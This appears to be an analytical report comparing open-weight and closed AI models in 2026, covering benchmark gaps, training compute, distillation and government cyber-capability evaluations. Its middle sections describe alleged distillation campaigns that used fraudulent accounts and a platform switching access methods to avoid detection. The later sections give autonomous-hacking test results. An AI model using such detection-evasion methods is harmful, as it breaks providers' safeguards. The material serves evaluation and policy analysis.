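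The individual scores are more trustworthy than the political message. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own results on GPQA Diamond, and it reports tests on which the Chinese models match or beat American ones. But the choice of tests can favour one side even if every score is accurate, and outsiders can't check whether PortBench does. Publishing its tasks would let outsiders rerun the benchmark, but would also let developers train on the tasks. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off between transparency and secrecy.

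Poor hosting is a less likely explanation here than in the 17-benchmark study, because CAISI downloaded the models' weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with the developers' recommended settings. Its GPQA Diamond scores matched the published ones, which rules out gross errors, though a fault that affected only tool use might not show up on a test of short questions. CAISI also limited how much text each model could read and write during a PortBench task, so a model that works well but uses a lot of text could reach the limit before it finished.

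### Unfamiliar questions or longer tasks?

PortBench is both private and agentic, so either property could explain a low score. CAISI's other tests can roughly separate the two effects. The table compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5 on four of them.

| | Short answers | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Public | GPQA Diamond: 90% and 96%, a gap of 6 points | SWE-bench Verified: 74% and 81%, a gap of 7 points |
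| Held-out | ARC-AGI-2: 46% and 79%, a gap of 33 points | PortBench: 44% and 78%, a gap of 34 points |

The gap between open and frontier models is about five times as wide on held-out tests as on public ones. It barely changes between short-answer and agentic tasks. On these figures alone, unfamiliarity with the test would explain nearly all of the widening.

The answer depends on which closed model is compared with GLM-5.2. The next table shows three closed models' odds of success, each divided by GLM-5.2's. The ratios are least reliable for PortBench, where the score is the share of hidden tests passed.

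| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| PortBench | 2.2 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

GPT-5.5's lead is large only on the private test. Claude Opus 4.8 has no lead on GPQA Diamond and the same lead on both programming tests, so its lead seems to depend on the type of task rather than on whether the test is private. Mythos Preview's lead seems to depend on both. Anthropic's models are unusually good at agentic work for their general ability, so comparing open models with them makes open models look worse at long tasks in particular.

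Other public agentic tests don't consistently show a wide gap either. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 almost matched Claude Opus 4.7 and trailed Opus 4.8 by about four points. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points.

CAISI's 2025 evaluations showed the same unevenness. In September, CAISI found that DeepSeek V3.1 was furthest behind in software engineering and cyber security, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. By December, CAISI had also tested Kimi K2 Thinking against GPT-5.

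| Test | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 89.8% | 89.3% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 86.9% | 83.8% | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0% | 56.2% | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| Cybench | 73.5% | 40.0% | 33.5 | 4.2 |

The open model trailed by twice as many points on SWE-bench Verified as on GPQA Diamond, but the gap was the same when measured in odds. The difference therefore comes from the scoring scale, not from a particular weakness in agentic programming. However, the open model was far behind on Cybench, a public set of agentic hacking exercises.

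Open models remained weak at cyber security in 2026. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a public set of hacking challenges, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%. DeepSeek's own report didn't include those challenges, PortBench or ARC-AGI-2. Scores may depend more on whether a developer aims for a test than on whether the test is secret. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek V4 Pro did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on little-known competition mathematics. Nearly every leading model gets such problems right, and developers may train their models on similar ones.

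An open model can also come close to the frontier on a test that is agentic and partly private. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) randomly split the 1,000 tasks in *MCP-Atlas* into two halves and published only one. A model has to find the right tools, such as search engines, databases and code repositories, among many distractors and combine the results. A typical solution takes about ten steps. The private half helps the researchers check whether models have been exposed to the public tasks.

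The best open model, GLM-5.1, completed 75.6% of all tasks. Meta's closed Muse Spark led with 82.2%, and GPT-5.5 was statistically level with GLM-5.1. Even if Muse Spark and GLM-5.1 had tied on the public half, Muse Spark's lead on the private half would have been only about 13 points, much smaller than GPT-5.5's 34-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro on PortBench. But a ten-step task is still fairly short, and the study included only three open models.

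Patel and colleagues provide a similar set-up for short problems in GIM, which has 615 public problems and 205 private ones. They tested all the models before releasing any of the problems, so their results give later researchers a baseline. If a new model does much better on the public problems than its private score predicts, it has probably been trained on them.

Newly written tests can serve the same purpose for models that came out before them. The advantage is temporary, as *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) points out, because a test that was new when its developers published it may be in training data a few months later. Recent examples disagree about the gap:

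- *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) asks short questions about videos with poor visibility. Kimi K3 scored 85.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.8%.
- *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) tests short programs for particular versions of a quantum-computing toolkit. Closed models averaged 54% and open ones 31%.
- Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes an agentic test on purpose-built websites with planted security flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run, more than any of the five closed models tested.

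None of these tests cleanly compares the best open and closed models. The quantum test compares averages, and the ten open models include weak ones. It also depends on remembering details of software versions, so the gap may mostly reflect open models' poorer recall. The security company behind the third test ran no Anthropic model, and its system divided the work into separate leads, which left the AI less planning to do than in a full attack. Each site had 14 flaws, so the open model's 93% is only one more flaw than the best closed model's 86%. Still, the video and security results show that an open model doesn't always fall far behind on a new test.

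There is less evidence about length alone. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, which Clark summarises, the lag was somewhat longer on extended simulated attacks than on narrow tasks. The comparison is useful because one organisation ran both kinds of test in the same field. But Mozilla found a lag of only 4.4 months on METR's tasks, some of which take a person many hours, though its figure comes from a fitted curve rather than a direct comparison between two models. Length may widen the gap, but probably by less than the PortBench scores suggest.

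### What a knowledge score still predicts

Benchmark scores are strongly correlated, which is the main argument for taking knowledge tests seriously despite these gaps. If one general ability drives performance on most tests, a high score on GPQA Diamond is also evidence of skill at programming and unfamiliar problems.

Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The typical rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones, such as mathematics and programming. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.68 means a model that beats another on one test also beats it on a test in a different category about three times in four.

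Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. Likewise, people who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the shared factor *g*.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such a factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. That sum captured about half of the variation, and every test had a positive weight. GPQA Diamond had the largest weight, 0.30. The private tests SimpleBench and WeirdML had weights of 0.27 and 0.26, and SWE-bench Verified had 0.23. Models that know more science therefore tend to do better on private tests and practical programming.

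The correlations probably overstate how well one test predicts another among current models because some of the tests cover models released years apart, as Epoch AI points out. Its component analysis also used models with similar results to fill in missing scores, which tends to make the data look more orderly than they are. The general factor accounts for half the variation, so a model can easily do well on one test and poorly on another.

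For open models, the cause of the correlations between test scores matters more than how strong they are. Epoch AI suggests there may be a single deep ability, so improving it helps on every task, or many separate abilities that tend to rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Past scores would look much the same in both cases. But if the abilities are separate, a developer with less money could concentrate on the well-known tests and fall behind elsewhere. Its knowledge scores would then be a worse predictor of its performance on other tasks than a richer rival's scores would be.

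Anthropic's Claude models offer a little evidence for separate abilities. The largest pattern in the data after the general factor is that they do better on agentic tasks, and worse on images and advanced mathematics, than their general level would suggest. The pattern is only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's focus on agentic programming.

Open models' own history supports the more favourable view. CAISI measured all of the scores below, although its set-up may have changed between evaluations.

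| Open model | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.3% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79.3% | 54.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 83.8% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4% | 73.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4% | 75.3% |

The models' practical programming scores tripled while their science scores rose. Training towards SWE-bench Verified may account for part of the programming gain, but some of it is real, because the best open models can now complete more than 40% of PortBench's hidden tests, which developers can't have trained on.

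Knowledge scores are much less useful for choosing between two models near the top. Claude Opus 4.8 got one fewer question right on GPQA Diamond than GLM-5.2, but scored 60.7% on PortBench, compared with 41.7% for GLM-5.2.

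## How did open models catch up, and does the method matter?

The best open models of 2025 came within a few months of the frontier with about a tenth of the training compute of leading closed models, by Epoch AI's rough estimates. Reaching a given level of capability takes less compute every year, which explains part of this. Open developers also built on published methods, trained smaller models on more text, used reinforcement learning and, in some cases, trained on closed models' answers. The method makes no difference to someone who downloads a model and finds that it can do the job, but it matters more for predicting whether a good score extends to tasks outside the tests, and whether open models would keep up if their developers lost access to closed ones.

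### The difference in training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates it for many models and labels its entries by confidence. The table also gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Kind | Released | Training compute, in units of 10²⁴ operations | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 126 |
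| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 33 | Likely | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open | May 2025 | 4.0 | Confident | 142 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 | Likely | 148 |

The comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the most reliable. Their ECI scores are almost the same, but DeepSeek-R1-0528, the open model, came out three months later and used about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5, also open, used about an eleventh as much compute as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower. Grok 4 used 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5, but Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so that ratio exaggerates Kimi K2.5's advantage.

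Closed developers rarely disclose their training compute, and Epoch AI lists no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so the ratio may have changed in 2026. The estimates also leave out experiments, which take up most of AI companies' compute spending, and, if a developer trained its model on another model's answers, the compute used to train that other model. The gap between companies' compute budgets is similar, though. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese open-model developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), combined.

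### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

The cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls as chips improve and algorithms need fewer operations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a program that classifies photographs with 93% accuracy. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe the relation between money and performance as

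p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer invests, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, p. As both functions improve over time, a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer who spends the same amount as before also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect.

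Suppose a capability requires a certain level of performance. A large company reaches that level first, a medium-sized one a few years later, and eventually an individual. By then, the same improvements have taken the large company well past that level. On this account, capabilities keep spreading while the leaders stay ahead.

Followers catch up completely only where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so leaders have almost nothing left to gain there. The near-tie on MMLU fits this pattern.

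The access effect alone seems too slow to explain a lag of a few months. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 30 months (3.3 halvings) to reach the leader's present level. In six months, the compute needed would fall only by a factor of 1.6, leaving a factor of about six unexplained. Language models may have improved faster than image classifiers, but the compute needed would have to halve about every 55 days to cover a tenfold difference in six months.

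If the compute estimates are roughly right, open developers must have had some advantage that the leaders lacked. The leaders' growing budgets make the catch-up harder to explain. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. They point out that publishing weights lets everyone else skip the cost of training. The access effect then has to reach only one developer willing to publish. The effect also increases the number of developers that could take over if that one stopped.

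### Published methods and original ones

Rivals learn what is possible from a leading company's product, even if the company keeps the method secret. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months, although it knew only the outline of the design. Its program scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Several developers produced "thinking" models within months of o1. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the gap between open and closed models as moving in cycles, in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did.

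Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A developer that learns a new method on the day of its release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still have to do research despite any copying. And the leaders and open developers can read each other's papers equally easily.

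Open developers have made important advances of their own. DeepSeek devised multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about the text it has read, and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. Epoch AI still thinks the leading labs probably innovate faster. OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and "thinking" models. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek.

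GRPO shows how a model can improve at problems with checkable answers without a better model to copy. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward r, say 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the text of each solution more or less likely, depending on how it compares with the others:

advantage = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

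If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. So a model can learn from a problem only if it sometimes solves it, and worked solutions from a stronger model can get it to that point.

Skills gained this way come from the model's own trial and error, so they don't depend on anyone else's model. But the method works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Many of the well-known tests come from these fields.

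Developers also train on more text for each parameter. Epoch AI finds that this ratio has grown 3.1-fold a year in open models since 2022. Epoch counts only active parameters, because many recent models use just a fraction of their parameters at a time. For instance, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token, or short piece of text.

Recent open models have trained on about 20 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla scaling laws recommended in 2022. Those laws are meant to produce the best model for a given amount of training compute. Open developers use training compute somewhat less efficiently in return for a smaller model that costs less to run. This helps diffusion, since more people can afford to use the model, but it doesn't explain how open developers managed with so little training compute. A smaller model can also store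 fewer facts, which is consistent with open models' weakness in recall.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In the original form, the student sees the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token and adjusts its own probabilities to match. It minimises

loss = −Σ q(w) log p(w)

where q(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, p(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the teacher gives 60% to one word and 35% to another. The student learns about both from a single example. Outsiders who use a closed model usually see only the word it chose, so the loss becomes −log p(w) for that word alone, and they need many more examples to learn the same thing.

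Distilling a closed model from outside usually takes the following steps:

1. The developer writes questions or tasks that cover the skills it wants.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning if possible.
3. It removes wrong or poor answers.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining text, one token at a time.
5. It often continues with reinforcement learning.

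In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B on answers from o1, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times. They selected about 5,000 answers and had GPT-4o mini translate them, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages.

A teacher model's reasoning is especially valuable to a student model because it shows how the teacher reached its answer. Closed developers typically hide most of their models' reasoning for that reason. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes attempts to extract it as among the most urgent threats. A teacher can also supply practice problems or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, so distillation and reinforcement learning are hard to separate in practice.

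### The accusations of 2026

Complaints about distillation go back at least to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that its efforts to block the practice hadn't eliminated it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

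Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from the same month, gave much more detail. In it, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic later accused Alibaba as well, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. To put these numbers in proportion, the table is based on 10,000 tokens per exchange, a guess by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that Epoch AI also uses.

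| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Rough amount of text, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | 28 million | 280 billion |

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. MiniMax's and Moonshot AI's alleged totals are therefore large enough to matter, while DeepSeek's is too small to explain much of its models' general ability. In September, Anthropic raised its count to nearly 200 million exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

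The dispute became political in July, after the release of Kimi K3. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection (NDTV, *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*). Moonshot AI attributed K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture.

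Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes him and researchers who pointed to the lack of published evidence and argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. By Xian's dates, Fable can't have shaped most of K3's training. But fine-tuning on a few billion tokens is a much smaller job, and earlier Claude models had been available for longer.

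Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of the answers he analysed. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but doesn't show how much or whether Moonshot AI collected it deliberately, since Claude's answers also circulate on the web. Comparisons of models' word choices have led some people to suspect that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's and later Google's output, and Epoch AI has heard people suspect that it trained on Anthropic's too.

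The best independent evidence of distillation from American models comes from Chinese researchers' publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into industry. This evidence mostly covers smaller models. For the flagship models, the public has to rely on Anthropic's account of its private logs. Anthropic says it matched account data to named staff and that other companies confirmed some of the activity, but it competes with the developers it accuses and campaigns for export controls on chips.

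How much distillation contributed is even less certain. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### What does a distilled model learn?

Early results from imitating ChatGPT were discouraging. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT, for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Crowd workers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They reproduced its confident style without its accuracy, and the researchers concluded that open developers would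 do better to improve their underlying models than to rely on imitation.

In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that distillation could achieve more when the examples contained long chains of reasoning and the student model started out stronger. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 model. Epoch AI reports these models' scores on GPQA Diamond and on two sets of competition mathematics problems, the harder of which is AIME.

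| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that without distillation, these students would have needed several times as much pretraining compute to match their scores on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude more on MATH. The savings vary so much between tests that the method shouldn't be judged by any single benchmark. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed across a broad range of skills several-fold. That is roughly the factor of six that falling compute needs leave unexplained, but both figures are too rough for the match to prove much.

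The results for R1's distilled students show that small students learn less, but not that distillation works better on easy tests than on hard ones. The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH and little of it on AIME, which seems to support the view that distillation copies easy test performance better than deeper ability. But part of that contrast comes from the scoring scale, and the two tests differ much less when measured in odds. R1's odds of solving a problem are 6.9 times the smallest student's on MATH and 9.7 times on AIME. For the largest student, the ratio is higher on MATH, at 2.2, than on AIME and GPQA Diamond, both at 1.5. The results include no long tasks.

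Epoch AI treats OpenAI's "mini" models as distilled from the company's larger models. GPT-5 mini performs nearly as well as GPT-5 overall: people preferred GPT-5's answers only about 56% of the time, and GPT-5 mini scores about four points lower on the ECI. But the mini models often do worse than the larger ones on tests that require a lot of factual recall.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at cyberattacks than its general scores imply. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so any training data taken from Claude would contain few answers to them. The idea is plausible but can't explain open models' weaknesses in general. Nobody filters requests to translate an ordinary program into another language, yet open models were also far behind on PortBench, CAISI's private test of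 that skill.

The alleged distillation campaigns are evidence that developers expect to gain more than test scores. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on agentic reasoning, tool use and programming, and that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But a model that only copies another model's successful runs gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, a skill that long tasks require. Lambert argues that robust reasoning typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning as well. Open developers with less compute can do less of it, which would widen the gap on long tasks even if distillation worked perfectly.

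### What if developers lose access to closed models' outputs?

Each route to a higher score leads to a different prediction:

| Route | Expected effect of losing access |
|---|---|
| Published methods | None directly. Progress depends on what the leaders publish and on researchers who change jobs. |
| Falling compute needs | None directly. Followers keep reaching old levels, at a pace that depends on their compute. |
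| More text per parameter | Little, unless closed models wrote the extra text. |
| Reinforcement learning | Little where programs can check answers. Slower progress where closed models supplied tasks or grades. |
| Distillation | Slower updates within months. Developers can still use open models as teachers, but those are already behind the frontier. |

Epoch AI thinks the three routes it considers (original research, copying methods and distillation) probably can't make up for a tenfold compute gap. Of the three, it thinks only distillation clearly helps the followers more than the leaders. If that is right, losing distillation would lengthen the lag but wouldn't stop open models from improving.

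The first reports fit this. In late November 2026 Z.ai was behind schedule with GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It released GLM-5.4 instead, built on an existing model. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot AI, which had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's were harder to access. If only one or two companies block distillation, developers may therefore mostly switch to distilling other companies' models. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released that same month, was only 64 days behind on Raschka's index. Either the safeguards came too late to affect that model, or they matter less than the sources suggest.

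A new restriction on computing power will make the effect hard to isolate. Since 19 November the US government has required licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects blocked distillation to hurt intermediate releases first and the loss of computing power to hurt the large training runs behind flagship models (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

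Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If it were the only open developer and its models were as far behind the frontier at release as before, a one-year interval would add three months to the average lag, because each model would go longer before being replaced. Releases from other developers would shorten that wait. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot AI and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than their rivals do, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips.

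## How large is the gap in cyber capability?

On most hacking tests in 2026, the best open models did about as well as closed models four to seven months older. That lag is about the same as on general indices, or slightly longer, but the gap in scores is far wider than on GPQA Diamond. In July, Kimi K3 came within a point of a leading closed model on GPQA Diamond, by its developer's figures, but scored less than half as high as the leading models at turning software flaws into working attacks. A newer open model, GLM-5.3, closed part of that gap in August.

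Hacking is easier to measure directly than the other dangerous abilities AI models may have. Researchers can have a model attack real software or a simulated company network, and a program can check whether the attack worked.

### AISI's study of the lag

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. It published its first estimate of open models' lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The study used two kinds of test.

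The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, 44 are harder, and the remaining eight need an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

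| Open model | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, but that range leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best closed model at hacking even when it came out, so DeepSeek V4 Pro was at least seven months behind on that test.

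AISI had previously found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In the new study, it used only 70 of its 96 narrow tasks to make the results comparable with older ones, so the lag on narrow tasks has probably shrunk. However, the 2025 tests were internal, and outsiders can't check the earlier estimate.

AISI treats the longer lag on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of these networks. On one of them, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The step counts can't show whether it lacked a skill that the next step required or couldn't sustain a long attack.

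Two other groups got similar results with different tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder.

### Kimi K3 and full control of the target

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. AISI and CAISI tested it together before its weights came out, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

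They also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the model receives the flawed version of V8 and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen markers record its progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code on the target, which amounts to full control. The score is the share of markers the model reaches.

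| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder read the exact ExploitBench scores off the institutes' chart. K3 scored more than two-fifths as high as the leaders without ever taking full control, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. Its failure to take full control on any of the 41 flaws doesn't prove that it can't, since a model that succeeded on as many as 9% of such flaws could still plausibly fail on all 41.

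The assessment gives no lag in months for K3. On ExploitBench, K3 scored below GPT-5.5, a closed model from April that scored 40.7% in CAISI's earlier tests. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in those tests and 24.4% in the later ones, so the results aren't perfectly comparable, but the three-point difference is too small to account for K3's shortfall.

### How the threshold sets the lag

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts in July. The size of the gap depends on which threshold on the test is used. Measured by first completion, open models may have been three months behind. The closed-model averages below come from Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated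 attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, and the six-in-ten result comes from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

| Threshold on The Last Ones | First closed model to reach it | Did Kimi K3 reach it in July? | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps on average | Claude Opus 4.6, February | Yes | About 5 months |
| 17 steps on average | Mythos Preview, April | Yes | About 3 months |
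| One completion in ten attempts | Mythos Preview, April | Yes | About 3 months |
| 22 steps on average | Mythos Preview, April | No | More than 3 months |
| Six completions in ten attempts | Mythos Preview, May | No | More than 2 months |

Raising the threshold from 16 steps to 17 shortens the lag by two months. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22, so closed models passed every level from 17 to 22 at the same time. The lag for an open model that averages 17 steps is therefore measured from April, when closed models first passed that level, even though its score is much closer to that of Opus 4.6, from February.

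Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, but excluding restricted models would make little difference to the completion threshold, because GPT-5.5, also from April, completed the network in three of ten attempts.

Whether a model completes the network also depends on luck and the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so an earlier open model might have finished if AISI had run it more often. K3 succeeded only once in ten attempts, but it may have been as reliable as Mythos Preview was in April, because a model with a 30% success rate would manage at most one success in ten about 15% of the time. K3 was clearly less reliable than the best models of July, which succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. A model with a 60% success rate would do as badly as K3 in only about one of every 600 sets of ten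 attempts.

How reliable a model needs to be depends on the target. An attacker whose model succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts, if failures have no consequences. That condition holds in The Last Ones, which has no penalty for setting off alarms. On a monitored network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so reliability matters much more.

### GLM-5.3 and the autumn tests

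In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the model's cyber capability "emergent" and says it grew faster than the company expected. However, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

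Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both models on ExploitBench.

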